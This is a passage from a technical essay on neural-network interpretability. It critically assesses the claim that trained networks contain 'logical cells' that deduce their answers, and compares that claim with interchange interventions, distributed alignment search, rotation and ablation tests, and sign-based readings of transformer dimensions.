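Belfiore and colleagues accept that their networks did not go beyond the output algebra, and they conclude that the next step is to study tasks that are not simply classification. At the end of the paper, they announce *Logical Information Cells II*, in which they again used coloured bars but replaced the chain of layers with recurrent networks, whose units feed their values back into the network at the next step. They then connected several recurrent networks together. They say these networks developed propositions outside the output algebra, and they consider this a weak positive answer to whether a network can invent logic.

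The paper cites this second part as an internal Huawei report from 2021. That report does not appear to have been published since, so other researchers cannot check which propositions the units encoded or how Belfiore and colleagues identified them.

A proposition outside the algebra would not be surprising by itself. Direction was one of the required outputs of the eye-and-hand network with one hidden layer, and that network already had units that were negative only for eye movements in a certain range of directions. "The eye moved in one of these directions" is not in the algebra of Eye, Hand and Both. A recurrent network also has to preserve information for later steps, which could produce units that split a class.

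To support the claim of invention, the report would need to show units that have two clear values and depend on an easily stated property, such as which bar is longer. The property should not be one of the required outputs, and the units should behave the same way on new images.

### Other accounts of encoding

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic have developed stricter definitions of encoding. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base, which is a set of logical sentences. The definition maps each state of the network to the truth assignments it represents. The network encodes the knowledge base if the states it settles into correspond to the assignments that make all the sentences true.

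The simplest example has four on-off units, A, B, h and C. Unit A always switches on and B always switches off. Unit h switches on if A or B was on, and C switches on if h was on. Whatever its initial state, the network settles with A, h and C on and B off. It encodes the sentences "A is true", "if A then C" and "if B then C".

In this example, Odense and d'Avila Garcez attach propositions only to A, B and C. They treat h as a hidden unit and count two states that differ only in h as the same. The 2021 hypothesis is about hidden units like h, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave without a meaning. An observer could still read h as "A or B", much as Belfiore and colleagues read their logical cells, but the proof that the network encodes the three sentences doesn't depend on this reading.

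The two approaches are compatible, because researchers can choose which units to interpret. If they chose the last hidden layer of a bar network, they could translate each pattern of values into the set of classes it leaves possible. But Odense and d'Avila Garcez want translations that are provably correct, whereas under the 80% rule a pattern only has to hold for most of the observed inputs.

Belfiore and Bennequin take a more abstract approach based on topos theory, and present it as a generalisation of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures. A topos is a mathematical setting with its own logic, which may have more truth values than "true" and "false". For a network whose layers form a chain, the truth values correspond to the layer from which a proposition is true. A chain of four layers has five truth values: true from the first, second, third or fourth layer onwards, or never true. If a proposition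 becomes true only at the third layer, neither it nor its negation is true at the first.

This makes precise the idea that the answer becomes more determined with depth. But the truth values depend only on the order of the layers, so an untrained network has the same ones, and we still need experiments to find out whether training has produced units that encode propositions. Much of this kind of research comes from a team led by the mathematician Laurent Lafforgue. Jia, Peng and colleagues (2024), who survey it in *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning*, consider it groundbreaking but write that its practical applicability is still debated.

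The philosopher David Chalmers asks for more in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. One of his goals is "thought logging", which would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A table of exclusions would not be enough for such a log. The table can show that a value of -1 rules out nested bars, but a unit can carry this information without the network believing anything about the bars.

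## Whether the network deduces its answer from these propositions

An observer with a table of exclusions can often work out the correct class from the units in the last hidden layer. This does not show that the network reaches its answer in the same way.

A network can contain units that encode propositions but not use them to deduce its answer. For example, a unit that excludes a class perfectly has no effect on the answer if all its outgoing weights are zero. A network can also perform well without a conclusive group, as the eye-and-hand network did in recognising hand movements when its classes were coded on a line.

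Belfiore and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the network deduces its answer. After the bar experiments, they leave open whether the weights show that the network uses deduction, but in the abstract they write that the weights "precisely perform the proofs". Their evidence is an analysis of the weights in the six-class network with the blue bar.

### How the researchers analysed the weights

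Belfiore and colleagues examined the 25 units in the last hidden layer three at a time, which gives 2,300 groups. For each group, they made a table with a row for every combination of the three units' values and a column for every class, entering 0 where the combination excludes the class and 1 where it does not. The group's logical score is the number of classes it can identify, so a conclusive group scores 6. They report that about 5% of groups were conclusive.

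They then used matrices, or rectangular arrays of numbers, to compare the logic with the weights. The matrix W holds the weights from the three units to the six outputs, so it has six rows and three columns. The matrix A holds the units' responses to each class. The paper leaves the layout of A unclear, but the calculation works if A has one row per unit and one column per class. For a unit that detects the blue bar, a type D unit and a type II unit, A would be:

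| Unit | D | IO | II | D, blue | IO, blue | II, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Type D | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| Type II | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |

Multiplying the two matrices gives M = WA, with six rows and six columns. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that the three units together add to the output for class i when the image belongs to class j. According to Belfiore and colleagues, if the network works logically, M should be close to the identity matrix, which has 1 in each diagonal entry and 0 everywhere else. They score each group with this formula:

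μ = Σ|Mᵢᵢ| - (1/6) Σ|Mᵢⱼ|

The first sum covers the six diagonal entries and the second covers all 36, with minus signs ignored in both. If all 36 entries have the same size, the score is 0. The identity matrix scores 6 - 1 = 5.

The main result is that groups with a higher logical score tended to have a higher μ. They also tended to have larger weights overall. The paper shows both correlations in figures but gives no coefficient for either. A straight line fitted the points well only after the researchers transformed the logical score.

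The points in these figures are not independent, because each unit belongs to 276 of the 2,300 groups. A single unit with unusually large weights therefore shifts 276 points.

### What chance would produce

Belfiore and colleagues found only one pair of units that could identify all the classes. No pair could do so with six classes, because two units have only four combinations of values. The exception may be units 1 and 25 in the network with four classes, though the paper does not specify the pair.

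If three units each took the value -1 or +1 at random for each of the six classes, the group would be conclusive 7.7% of the time. Each class would have one of eight possible combinations of values, giving 8⁶ = 262,144 possible arrangements. The group is conclusive if all six combinations differ, which happens in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 of them. The reported 5% is no higher than the chance rate, so it gives no sign that training favoured conclusive groups.

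The paper's list of unit types suggests an even lower share. By our count, 25 conclusive groups consist of a blue unit, a type D unit and the type II unit, and at most 16 other groups can be conclusive. Each of those 16 would combine a mixed unit, a unit that separates D only when blue is absent, and a unit that separates II only when blue is present. The total is 25 to 41 of the 2,300 groups, or 1.1% to 1.8%. The paper does not give enough detail to explain the difference from 5%.

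We would expect a low share from a layer in which many units divide the classes in the same way, because a group needs three different divisions. The low share does not weaken the first claim, since an observer needs only one conclusive group. But finding such a group is not strong evidence of logical organisation, because we would expect about 177 of 2,300 random groups to be conclusive.

This comparison assumes that each unit has a constant value for each class, which is itself a result of training. Only the arrangement of those values across the classes is no better than chance.

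### Why M cannot approach the identity

Every column of M is a mixture of the same three columns, the weights of the three units, so M has rank at most 3. The identity matrix has rank 6, because none of its columns is a mixture of the others. If the closest rank-3 matrix is subtracted from the identity, the squared entries of the difference still add up to half the total for the identity. The network does not need the identity itself, because adding the same amount to all six outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this only lowers the required rank to 5.

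Three units can still pick the right class, because the answer depends only on which output is largest. Each column of A gives the coordinates of one corner of a cube. Suppose that the three weights for each output are the coordinates of its own class's corner. M is then:

| Output | D | IO | II | D, blue | IO, blue | II, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -3 |
| IO | 1 | 3 | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
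| II | -1 | 1 | 3 | -3 | -1 | 1 |
| D, blue | 1 | -1 | -3 | 3 | 1 | -1 |
| IO, blue | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| II, blue | -3 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 3 |

The largest entry in every column of M is the 3 on the diagonal, so these invented weights always give the correct answer, even though M looks very different from the identity matrix.

The same example shows two problems with the score. The diagonal entries add up to 18 and all the entries, without their signs, add up to 56, so μ is 18 - 56/6, or about 8.7, which is higher than the identity's score of 5. Doubling every weight would double μ without changing any answers. Reversing the sign of every weight would leave μ at 8.7, but the correct class would then have the lowest output in every column, so the three units would always choose the wrong class.

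Since μ grows with the weights, the two reported correlations may be largely the same result. They also have a simple explanation that does not involve deduction. Training tends to strengthen the weights from units whose values differ between classes, because those units help reduce the loss. These are also the units that exclude classes.

A better measure would be the share of conclusive groups in which the largest entry of every column of M is on the diagonal. If we shuffled the six rows of M, at most one of the 720 orders would pass this test, so a group would rarely pass by luck. In their abstract, Belfiore and colleagues write that multiplying the matrices of conclusive groups recovers the classification. They don't report how many groups they checked or how many passed.

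### Deduction or a vote

Even if the network passed this test, a weighted sum may not count as deduction. One reason to think it does is that a weighted sum can carry out elimination exactly. In the table above, each output adds the values of the units that are at +1 for its class and subtracts the values of the others. For the correct class, all three units contribute +1. For any other class, each unit that excludes it contributes -1. The output therefore equals 3 minus twice the number of exclusions, so the class with no exclusions has the highest output.

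Elimination therefore predicts that a unit's weight for a class should have the same sign as its constant value for that class, and should be close to zero if the unit can take either value. The paper does not report whether the weights fit this pattern. Even if they did, that would not show that the network uses elimination, because neural collapse, which lines up the readout weights with the class averages, would produce very similar weights. On ordinary inputs, counting exclusions and finding the most similar class average can be the same calculation.

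The readout can be called a vote rather than a deduction because a weighted sum can still give an answer when the premises conflict. For example, the last layer of the circular bar network had 15 type D units and 10 type II units. Suppose that each unit is at +1 for its own class and that all the readout weights are -1 or +1, following the pattern above. For a partly overlapping image, all 25 units should be at -1. If one type II unit is at +1 by mistake, it excludes D and IO, while the other nine exclude II. Strict deduction would then lead to a contradiction. The weighted sum gives 23 for IO, 7 for II and -7 for D, so the network still answers IO. It would switch to II only if at least six of the ten type II units were wrong.

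Ten units with the same message also have ten times the influence of one on a weighted sum, whereas stating a premise ten times adds nothing to a proof. Belfiore and colleagues regard this redundancy as useful and believe the network uses both logic and statistics.

The final step is better described as a vote, unless a single unit's weights are large enough to outweigh all the other units combined, giving it a veto over a class. This is unlikely in a layer with so many near-duplicates, but anyone with the trained weights could check. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that each vote is still an exclusion, and that the vote agrees with the proof whenever the units are correct.

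The weight analysis also covers only the readout. If the network does a proof in several steps, the earlier steps must happen in the tanh layers before the readout, where a unit can compute functions that a weighted sum cannot. Belfiore and colleagues do not report a similar analysis of those layers.

### Rounding and removing units

To find out how a unit's value affects the network's answer, researchers have to change that value inside the trained network and see how the answer changes. A correlation between logic and weights cannot show this effect, and Belfiore and colleagues report no experiments that change a unit's value.

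The simplest test would be to replace every value in the last hidden layer with -1 or +1, according to its sign, and recalculate the output without retraining. If the error rate stayed the same, the network's accuracy would not depend on the small differences in value that an observer discards. The deepest bar networks would probably pass, because their values are already close to -1 or +1.

The result would be harder to predict for the eye-and-hand network, whose classes lie on a line. If the network could no longer recognise hand movements after rounding, it must have been using intermediate values. If it still could, the information must lie in combinations of signs that are not captured by the exclusions, because each exclusion is based on a single unit.

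Ablation means switching off a unit, for instance by fixing its value at 0, and measuring how much worse the answers get. Neromyliotis and Moschovakis retrained their network each time they removed neurons from its input, so their results show only what information the remaining neurons contained. To find out what information a trained network uses, researchers have to ablate units without changing its weights.

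Redundancy makes ablation hard to interpret, because switching off one of 15 type D units may change nothing even if the network relies heavily on the group. A more informative test would be to switch off all the units except one conclusive group and count how many of the six classes the network still identifies. With rounded values, this is the same as checking whether the largest entries of M are on its diagonal.

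### Copying values from another input

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. Researchers run the network on the source and record the values of one or more units. They then run it on the base, but replace those units' values with the recorded ones and let the later layers compute a new answer. They must use the hypothesis to predict this answer beforehand.

For example, the base could be a disjoint image without a blue bar, and the source could be a partly overlapping image with one. The researchers would copy only the five blue-detecting units from the source into the base. If the network uses these units for the proposition "blue is present", the answer should change from "D without blue" to "D with blue", and the source's overlap should have no effect.

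The network might fail this test even if it uses the proposition. Twelve other units respond to overlap only when blue is present or only when it is absent, and the two mixed units also depend on blue. All 14 would keep their values from the base and might outweigh the five. Training a network with only three units in its last hidden layer could avoid this problem. Each unit would then affect the answer, so copying a single value would test whether the network uses the proposition.

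Interchange interventions could also distinguish deduction from voting. In the circular bar network, researchers could start with a disjoint image and copy the type II units from a nested one. Both types of unit would then be at +1, and the exclusions would rule out all three classes, so the deductive account would predict no answer. With the equal weights assumed earlier, the voting account would predict D, because there are more type D units.

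*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for such tests, called interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of all base-source pairs for which the network and a proposed algorithm give the same output after the same replacement is made in both. The test covers only states that can be assembled from values that real inputs produce, so even with a score of 100%, the network and the algorithm may disagree in other states. This limit follows from a definition in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026).

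### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation that passes an interchange test may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

In the first of two searches for explanations, the researchers looked for parts of the network that still gave every correct answer when everything else was removed. They found 85 such parts, known as circuits. They then tried to describe each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a threshold that divides the unit's values into true and false. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent descriptions.

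The second search was for units that could represent the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms for XOR. It kept only the assignments of units to steps that had an interchange accuracy of 100%. There were 159 of these, including assignments for both algorithms.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. In the second search, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

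Some of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the totals. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas use the same pairs of units, but a unit that means "A or B" in one formula means "neither A nor B" in the other. The formulas differ only in which of the unit's values counts as true, so most people would call them one explanation in two notations.

Logical cells avoid one source of ambiguity about which gate a unit computes. In the XOR networks, a unit may take several different values, so the gate it seems to compute can depend on the threshold. One unit in the example counts as "if A then B" with a threshold of 0.151 and as "not A" with a threshold of 0.397. If a unit's values all lie near -1 or +1, every threshold in the gap divides them the same way.

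But it is still ambiguous which units carry out the proof. The circular bar network has 150 pairs of units that are each enough to identify the class, and the readout adds up all 25 units, so there is no reason to single out one pair as the network's proof. It would be more accurate to say that the layer contains two propositions, each repeated many times.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may be equally useful to researchers who only want to predict and control a network. But the claim that the network itself reasons by elimination describes one particular process, so rival explanations that pass the same tests weaken it.

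### When the test is too easy to pass

Researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into a new set of variables, and then copy the values of some of those variables instead of individual units. They do this because the network may spread a proposition over many units. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any explanation fit.

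Sutter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The conditions include that no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's steps. A completely saturated last layer would violate the first condition, because all inputs of a class would produce the same activity. In practice, small differences usually remain, and a complex map could use them.

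In one test of how far this happens in practice, the network receives four groups of numbers and has to decide whether "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" have the same truth value. With the most complex map, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately reached an interchange accuracy of more than 80% on an untrained network.

The language models' task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The alignment reached 100% on untrained models. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task, because the map had in effect learned part of the task itself.

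This criticism is much weaker against logical cells, because the exclusion table assigns each proposition to an individual unit. Sutter and colleagues also tested copying individual units without first transforming the activity, which generally gave the lowest accuracy. Success under this restriction would therefore be stronger evidence than success with a flexible map. However, the restricted test could miss a proposition that the network uses but no single unit carries. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), researchers typically consider it too strong to assume that information in deep networks lines up with individual units.

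Two of their checks would apply directly to logical cells. One is to repeat the test on an untrained network of the same design, where it should fail. The other is to test on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the language models on names they had not used to train the map, accuracy was low. For the bars, researchers could compile the table of exclusions from bars of lengths 2, 4, 6 and 8, then carry out the interchange interventions on bars of lengths 3, 5 and 7. The four-class network classified both sets equally well, so if the predictions failed on the new lengths, that would be evidence against the table rather than against the network's ability to do the task.

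## How to tell logical cells from a distributed code

Before researchers can test whether a network uses a proposition, they have to decide whether to look for it in one unit, in several, or in a pattern across the whole layer. They usually call these options "local" and "distributed", but those two words cover three separate questions.

### Three questions behind two words

One question is whether a unit's activity is two-valued or graded. A fully saturated unit stays near -1 or +1, whereas a unit that follows a smooth wave can take any value in between.

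Another way to tell them apart is to count the units needed to identify an item. A single type D unit identifies a disjoint image when the unit takes its value for D, whereas an observer of a distributed code has to read several units.

The last question is whether single units carry meaning at all. A direction in a layer's activity is a weighted sum of the units' values, such as 0.6 times unit A plus 0.8 times unit B. A proposition may be easy to read from such a sum but impossible to read from either unit alone. A single unit is the special case in which every other weight is zero.

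The 2021 experiments contain examples of several combinations:

| Example | Activity | Needed to identify an item | Where the meaning lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type D unit in the deepest circular bar network | Two-valued | One unit, for D | Single units |
| Units 1 and 25 in the four-class bar network | Two-valued | Two units | Single units |
| Wave units in the first layer of the circular bar network | Graded | Several units, for a bar's position | Not tested |
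| Hand, in the eye-and-hand network with its classes on a line | Graded | Many units | A direction |

The last row is our own inference. This network recognised hand movements well even though its units could not always identify them by exclusion. Because the target output for Hand was 0, the weighted sum that feeds the output unit must be close to zero for Hand. That sum measures the units' activity along a single direction.

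Units 1 and 25 are the hard case because their code is both discrete and distributed. Each unit has only two values, and each value excludes two of the four classes, so both are logical cells. But neither identifies a class by itself, and each helps represent all four. Two-valued activity therefore can't rule out a distributed code. Belfiore and colleagues take a similar view of the brain. They consider assemblies of neurons more important than single neurons for perception and memory, but add that these assemblies rely on the "personalities" of the individual cells.

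### What the dispute over selective neurons adds

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they found neurons that respond to very few things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005) that a neuron in a patient with epilepsy responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost no other pictures. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009) that highly selective neurons support local coding theories. Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) that such neurons are also compatible with distributed codes, and that a local theory must be able to specify which things each unit represents.

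The dispute gives us two criteria for logical cells. The first concerns the number of items tested. Suppose that a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 people and objects that a patient knows. In a session with 100 randomly chosen pictures, it will respond to 0.5 pictures on average. By our calculation, about three-quarters of such neurons that respond to any picture will respond to exactly one, and will therefore look like cells for a single concept.

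The other criterion comes from Plaut and McClelland, who require that the list of items be settled before anyone calls a unit selective. The bar experiments do well on both criteria because the researchers could plot each unit's response to every possible image, and the output classes give a fixed list of items. Researchers can't plot every possible response or fix the list of items for a neuron in the human brain or a unit in a large language model.

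### Measuring selectivity

Researchers often summarise a unit's responses in one number. A common index takes the class that produces the highest average activity and compares it with the average over all the other classes:

selectivity = (highest - others) / (highest + others)

The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. It requires activity that is never negative, so we have to rescale a tanh unit's activity to run from 0 to 1 before computing the index. The table gives the index for four units, three from the four-class bar network and one invented example. IO stands for partial overlap and D for disjoint bars.

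| Unit | Green inside red | IO | D | Red inside green | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type D, high for D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Type D, low for D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Invented graded unit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two type D units divide the classes in exactly the same way, and the readout can use either one equally well by reversing the sign of its weights. Yet one has the highest possible selectivity and the other looks almost unselective. Unit 1 has the same selectivity as the graded unit, even though the graded unit cannot reliably exclude any class if its values vary widely around these averages. The index was designed for units that signal one thing by being active, but a logical cell often signals by being inactive.

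A better description of a logical cell gives the share of responses at each end of its range, separately for each class. Belfiore and colleagues' detection program records these shares.

### Rotating the activity

If single units are special, rotating a layer's activations should make its code harder to interpret. A rotation replaces the units' values with an equal number of weighted sums that preserve all distances between activation patterns. It loses no information, and a linear readout can produce exactly the same outputs if its weights are rotated too.

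Tanh breaks this symmetry because it limits each unit's activity to between −1 and 1. A direction that combines several units has no such limits of its own, so nothing pushes the activity along it towards two values.

Rotating units 1 and 25 by 45 degrees shows what happens. The new values are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 25 | Sum / √2 | Difference / √2 |
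|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green inside red | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| IO | +1 | -1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| D | -1 | +1 | 0 | -1.41 |
| Red inside green | -1 | -1 | -1.41 | 0 |

Each rotated direction has three values instead of two, but the directions identify classes more directly. The sum reaches +1.41 only for green inside red, and the difference reaches +1.41 only for IO. The rotation preserves the information, yet a code that was distributed over units is nearly local over the new directions. Whether a code counts as distributed therefore depends on the axes, so there must be some other reason to use the units as axes, such as the fact that they are two-valued.

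A rotation test on a trained network would compare its units with many random directions. In the deepest circular bar network, the number of peaks is evidence that the units are special, but the narrowness of the peaks is not. Every direction should show narrow peaks, because all images of a class produce nearly the same activity throughout the layer. However, each of the 25 units gives two of the three classes the same value, whereas a random direction will almost always give them three different values. We calculate that a random direction typically separates D from IO by about 1.5 and IO from nested bars by about 1.3, while for every unit one of these gaps is 2 and the other is 0.

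If the units passed, this would show that tanh and training had aligned the code with them. Later layers might still not depend on that alignment, because the readout works equally well with any rotation of the code.

### Deleting units

Deleting units tests more directly whether a network uses them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deleted units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicted its importance for overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that losing one unit may make a network much worse at a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss so that training raised or lowered selectivity. Networks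 with less selective units could classify images just as well, and sometimes better.

These results come from large classifiers with graded units, so they may not hold for the bar networks. They still show that researchers should count errors for each class separately and should not use selectivity in place of a deletion test.

Deleting a unit would cause a different pattern of errors across classes under each code. If each class had its own unit, deleting that unit would mainly harm its own class. If the answer depended on units 1 and 25 alone, deleting either would harm all four classes. Without unit 1, the network could not tell green inside red from D, or IO from red inside green. Without unit 25, it would confuse green inside red with IO, and D with red inside green. If the code spread each class over many directions, deleting one unit should cause small losses across many classes.

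The four-class network has 23 other units in the same layer, so a researcher would have to delete those first or train a network with only two units in that layer. Belfiore and colleagues discuss stability and ask whether losing a few cells would destroy a layer's logical information, but they do not report testing this.

The value that replaces a deleted unit's output also matters, and is usually 0 or the unit's average over many inputs. Suppose a type II unit is at +1 for the 10% of images that are nested and at -1 for the rest. Its average is -0.8, so fixing it there gives the readout nearly the "not nested" value for every image. A value of 0 favours neither side, but the unit never takes that value in normal operation. Researchers should therefore try both.

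### Learning where to look

Random rotations can show that units are unusual, but they are unlikely to find the direction that carries a particular proposition. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation to find that direction. The method freezes the network and adjusts only the rotation. At each step it copies the values of some rotated directions from the network's run on one input into its run on another, compares the network's new answer with the answer a proposed algorithm would give, and changes the rotation to reduce the difference.

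They explain the need for it with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. Two hidden units, which have no tanh, hold these inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. It always answers correctly:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true | -0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
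| True, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

If the first unit stood for the first input, copying its value from the second row into the first should change the answer to "true". But 0.60 and 0.94 add to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we undo the rotation before copying and restore it afterwards, the sum is 1.88 and the answer changes as predicted. The network represents its two inputs separately, but not in separate units.

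Their main experiment trains a feed-forward network with three layers of ReLU units on the equality task that Sutter and colleagues later used in their warning about flexible maps. The task has four objects, w, x, y and z, each a random list of numbers, and two equalities, "w equals x" and "y equals z". The network had perfect accuracy, even on objects that were not in its training data.

The natural algorithm works out the two equalities and then compares them. Geiger and colleagues tested it with the learned rotation, with a search through alignments that assigned a group of neighbouring units to each equality, and with the alignment of original units closest to the learned rotation. The scores below are interchange accuracies, and guessing would give about 0.50.

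| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation, 16 units, 1 direction per equality | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Learned rotation, 16 units, 2 directions per equality | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned rotation, 16 units, 8 directions per equality | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Learned rotation, 32 units, 16 directions per equality | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Search through groups of units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
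| Original units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, one well-chosen direction per equality scored higher than any assignment of original units the researchers tried. This is good evidence that a small network can carry out a logical procedure using propositions that no single unit encodes. The scores fall in later layers, probably because the network has already combined the two equalities into the answer.

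The proposition "w equals x" also lies outside the output algebra, which here contains only "same", "different" and the two useless propositions. Belfiore and colleagues looked at single units in the 2021 networks and found no case where the networks went beyond their output algebra. The equality network did go beyond its output algebra, but an observer who looked only at single units might well have missed this.

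A second learned rotation tested whether the direction for "w equals x" merely stored the identity of w. It scored about 0.51, no better than guessing. The same test gave a different result in BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A learned rotation found the relation between two words with a score of 1.00, compared with 0.47 for the closest original units. But the second rotation split that relation into the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98, so the apparent proposition was only a record of both words.

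The advantage over single units is less certain than the table suggests. The search through groups of units scored 0.60, but another assignment of original units reached 0.73, so the search missed a better assignment. Neither method was restricted to one unit per equality. The nine search scores printed for BERT are identical to those for the small network, which must be a copying error. The error is probably in the BERT table, because the text confirms the 0.60 for the small network. The learned scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the examples used to train the rotation.

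A learned rotation can also never do worse than the original units if the search succeeds, because the search can leave the activity unrotated. The informative result is therefore how much better it does. Geiger and colleagues found that the method could not raise the score on small untrained networks, but could on untrained networks whose layers were far larger than their input. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies a version of the method to the language model Alpaca. This version also learns the number of directions, which makes comparisons with untrained networks even more important.

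For the deepest bar networks, the logical-cell hypothesis predicts almost no advantage for the learned rotation, but nobody has reported this comparison. The rotation's large advantage in the equality network is not evidence against logical cells in general, because that network's units were ReLUs and its propositions were intermediate steps in an early layer. Belfiore and colleagues found their clearest cells in the last hidden layer, where the propositions are about the answer.

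### Superposition, and why small tasks rarely need it

Another reason to expect meaning in directions is that a network may have more features to represent than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word names an animal". In superposition, the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and allowing the directions to overlap.

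Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is present, the readout for A is 1 and the readouts for B and C are -0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When A and B are both present, they interfere and their readouts fall to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well when features rarely occur together, but neither unit has a clear meaning on its own.

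The 2021 tasks put little pressure on the last hidden layer to do this. Six exclusive classes need at most five directions, and the three-bar network had 25 units. With so many spare units, training produced duplicates instead, such as 15 type D units in one layer. The triangular output code in the eye-and-hand task did place three classes in two units, but that code was designed rather than learned, and exclusive classes can never interfere because they never occur together.

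Logical cells found in such a roomy layer are therefore weak evidence about networks that have to represent thousands of features at once. One could reduce the room by making the last hidden layer narrower. Three two-valued units can distinguish eight exclusive classes, but they can't give each class its own unit. We would expect units like 1 and 25, which divide the classes into larger groups, to replace the type D and type II units. If intermediate values appeared instead, we would conclude that the two-valued code depends on having spare room.

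### Single dimensions in trained transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have far more to represent. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, a token has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers whose positions are called dimensions. Each layer mostly adds to the hidden state, with no tanh to favour one set of axes over another, so many researchers look for meaning in learned directions.

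Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims*, an Amazon Web Services paper, that the original dimensions are enough, and that each dimension's sign carries its content while its size carries confidence. The method takes 50 example tokens for a concept such as "animal" and finds the dimensions whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores a new token by the share of those dimensions that have the expected sign. Across four language models and 175 concepts, a random token for the concept outscored a random other token at least 97% of the time.

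Each dimension has a much weaker role than a logical cell, although this sounds close to a layer of them. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, repeat the analysis with a revised procedure. For each concept's best single dimension, they average the share of the concept's tokens with the expected sign and the share of other tokens with the opposite sign. This average is between 0.85 and 0.88, compared with about 0.64 for random sets of tokens. A dimension could reach this level by being positive for 90% of animal words and 15% of all others. A negative sign would then count against "animal", much as a logical cell's value excludes a class, but a positive sign would be little evidence for it, because in a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens only about one in 900 of the positive ones would be among the 50 animal words.

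Changing the signs inside a running model confirms that the dimensions work in large groups, which makes this a distributed code by the definitions used here. When Nalagatla reversed the signs of all of a concept's dimensions but kept their sizes, the model's scores for words belonging to the concept fell by 5 to 24 points for most concepts. Reversing the same number of random dimensions had much less effect. Reversing a single dimension did nothing, and reversing a group had an effect only beyond about 200 to 500 dimensions.

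The evidence that the original dimensions are special is weaker. *Bag of Dims* includes comparisons with untrained models and with shuffled signs, but not with a random rotation of the trained model's hidden states. Two simple calculations suggest how much a rotation might preserve:

- If two hidden states are 60 degrees apart, their signs will agree on about two-thirds of random directions, compared with half for unrelated states. Over thousands of directions, this difference is easy to detect.
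- If we replace every value in a randomly rotated state with its sign, the result still has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original, where 1 means the same direction.

Signs would therefore carry a lot of information on almost any axes. This affects how to interpret one of the main results, that predictions made from only the signs of the last hidden state included the right token among the top five 60% to 93% of the time. Shuffling the signs among the dimensions reduced that rate to zero, but shuffling would also ruin a rotated code.

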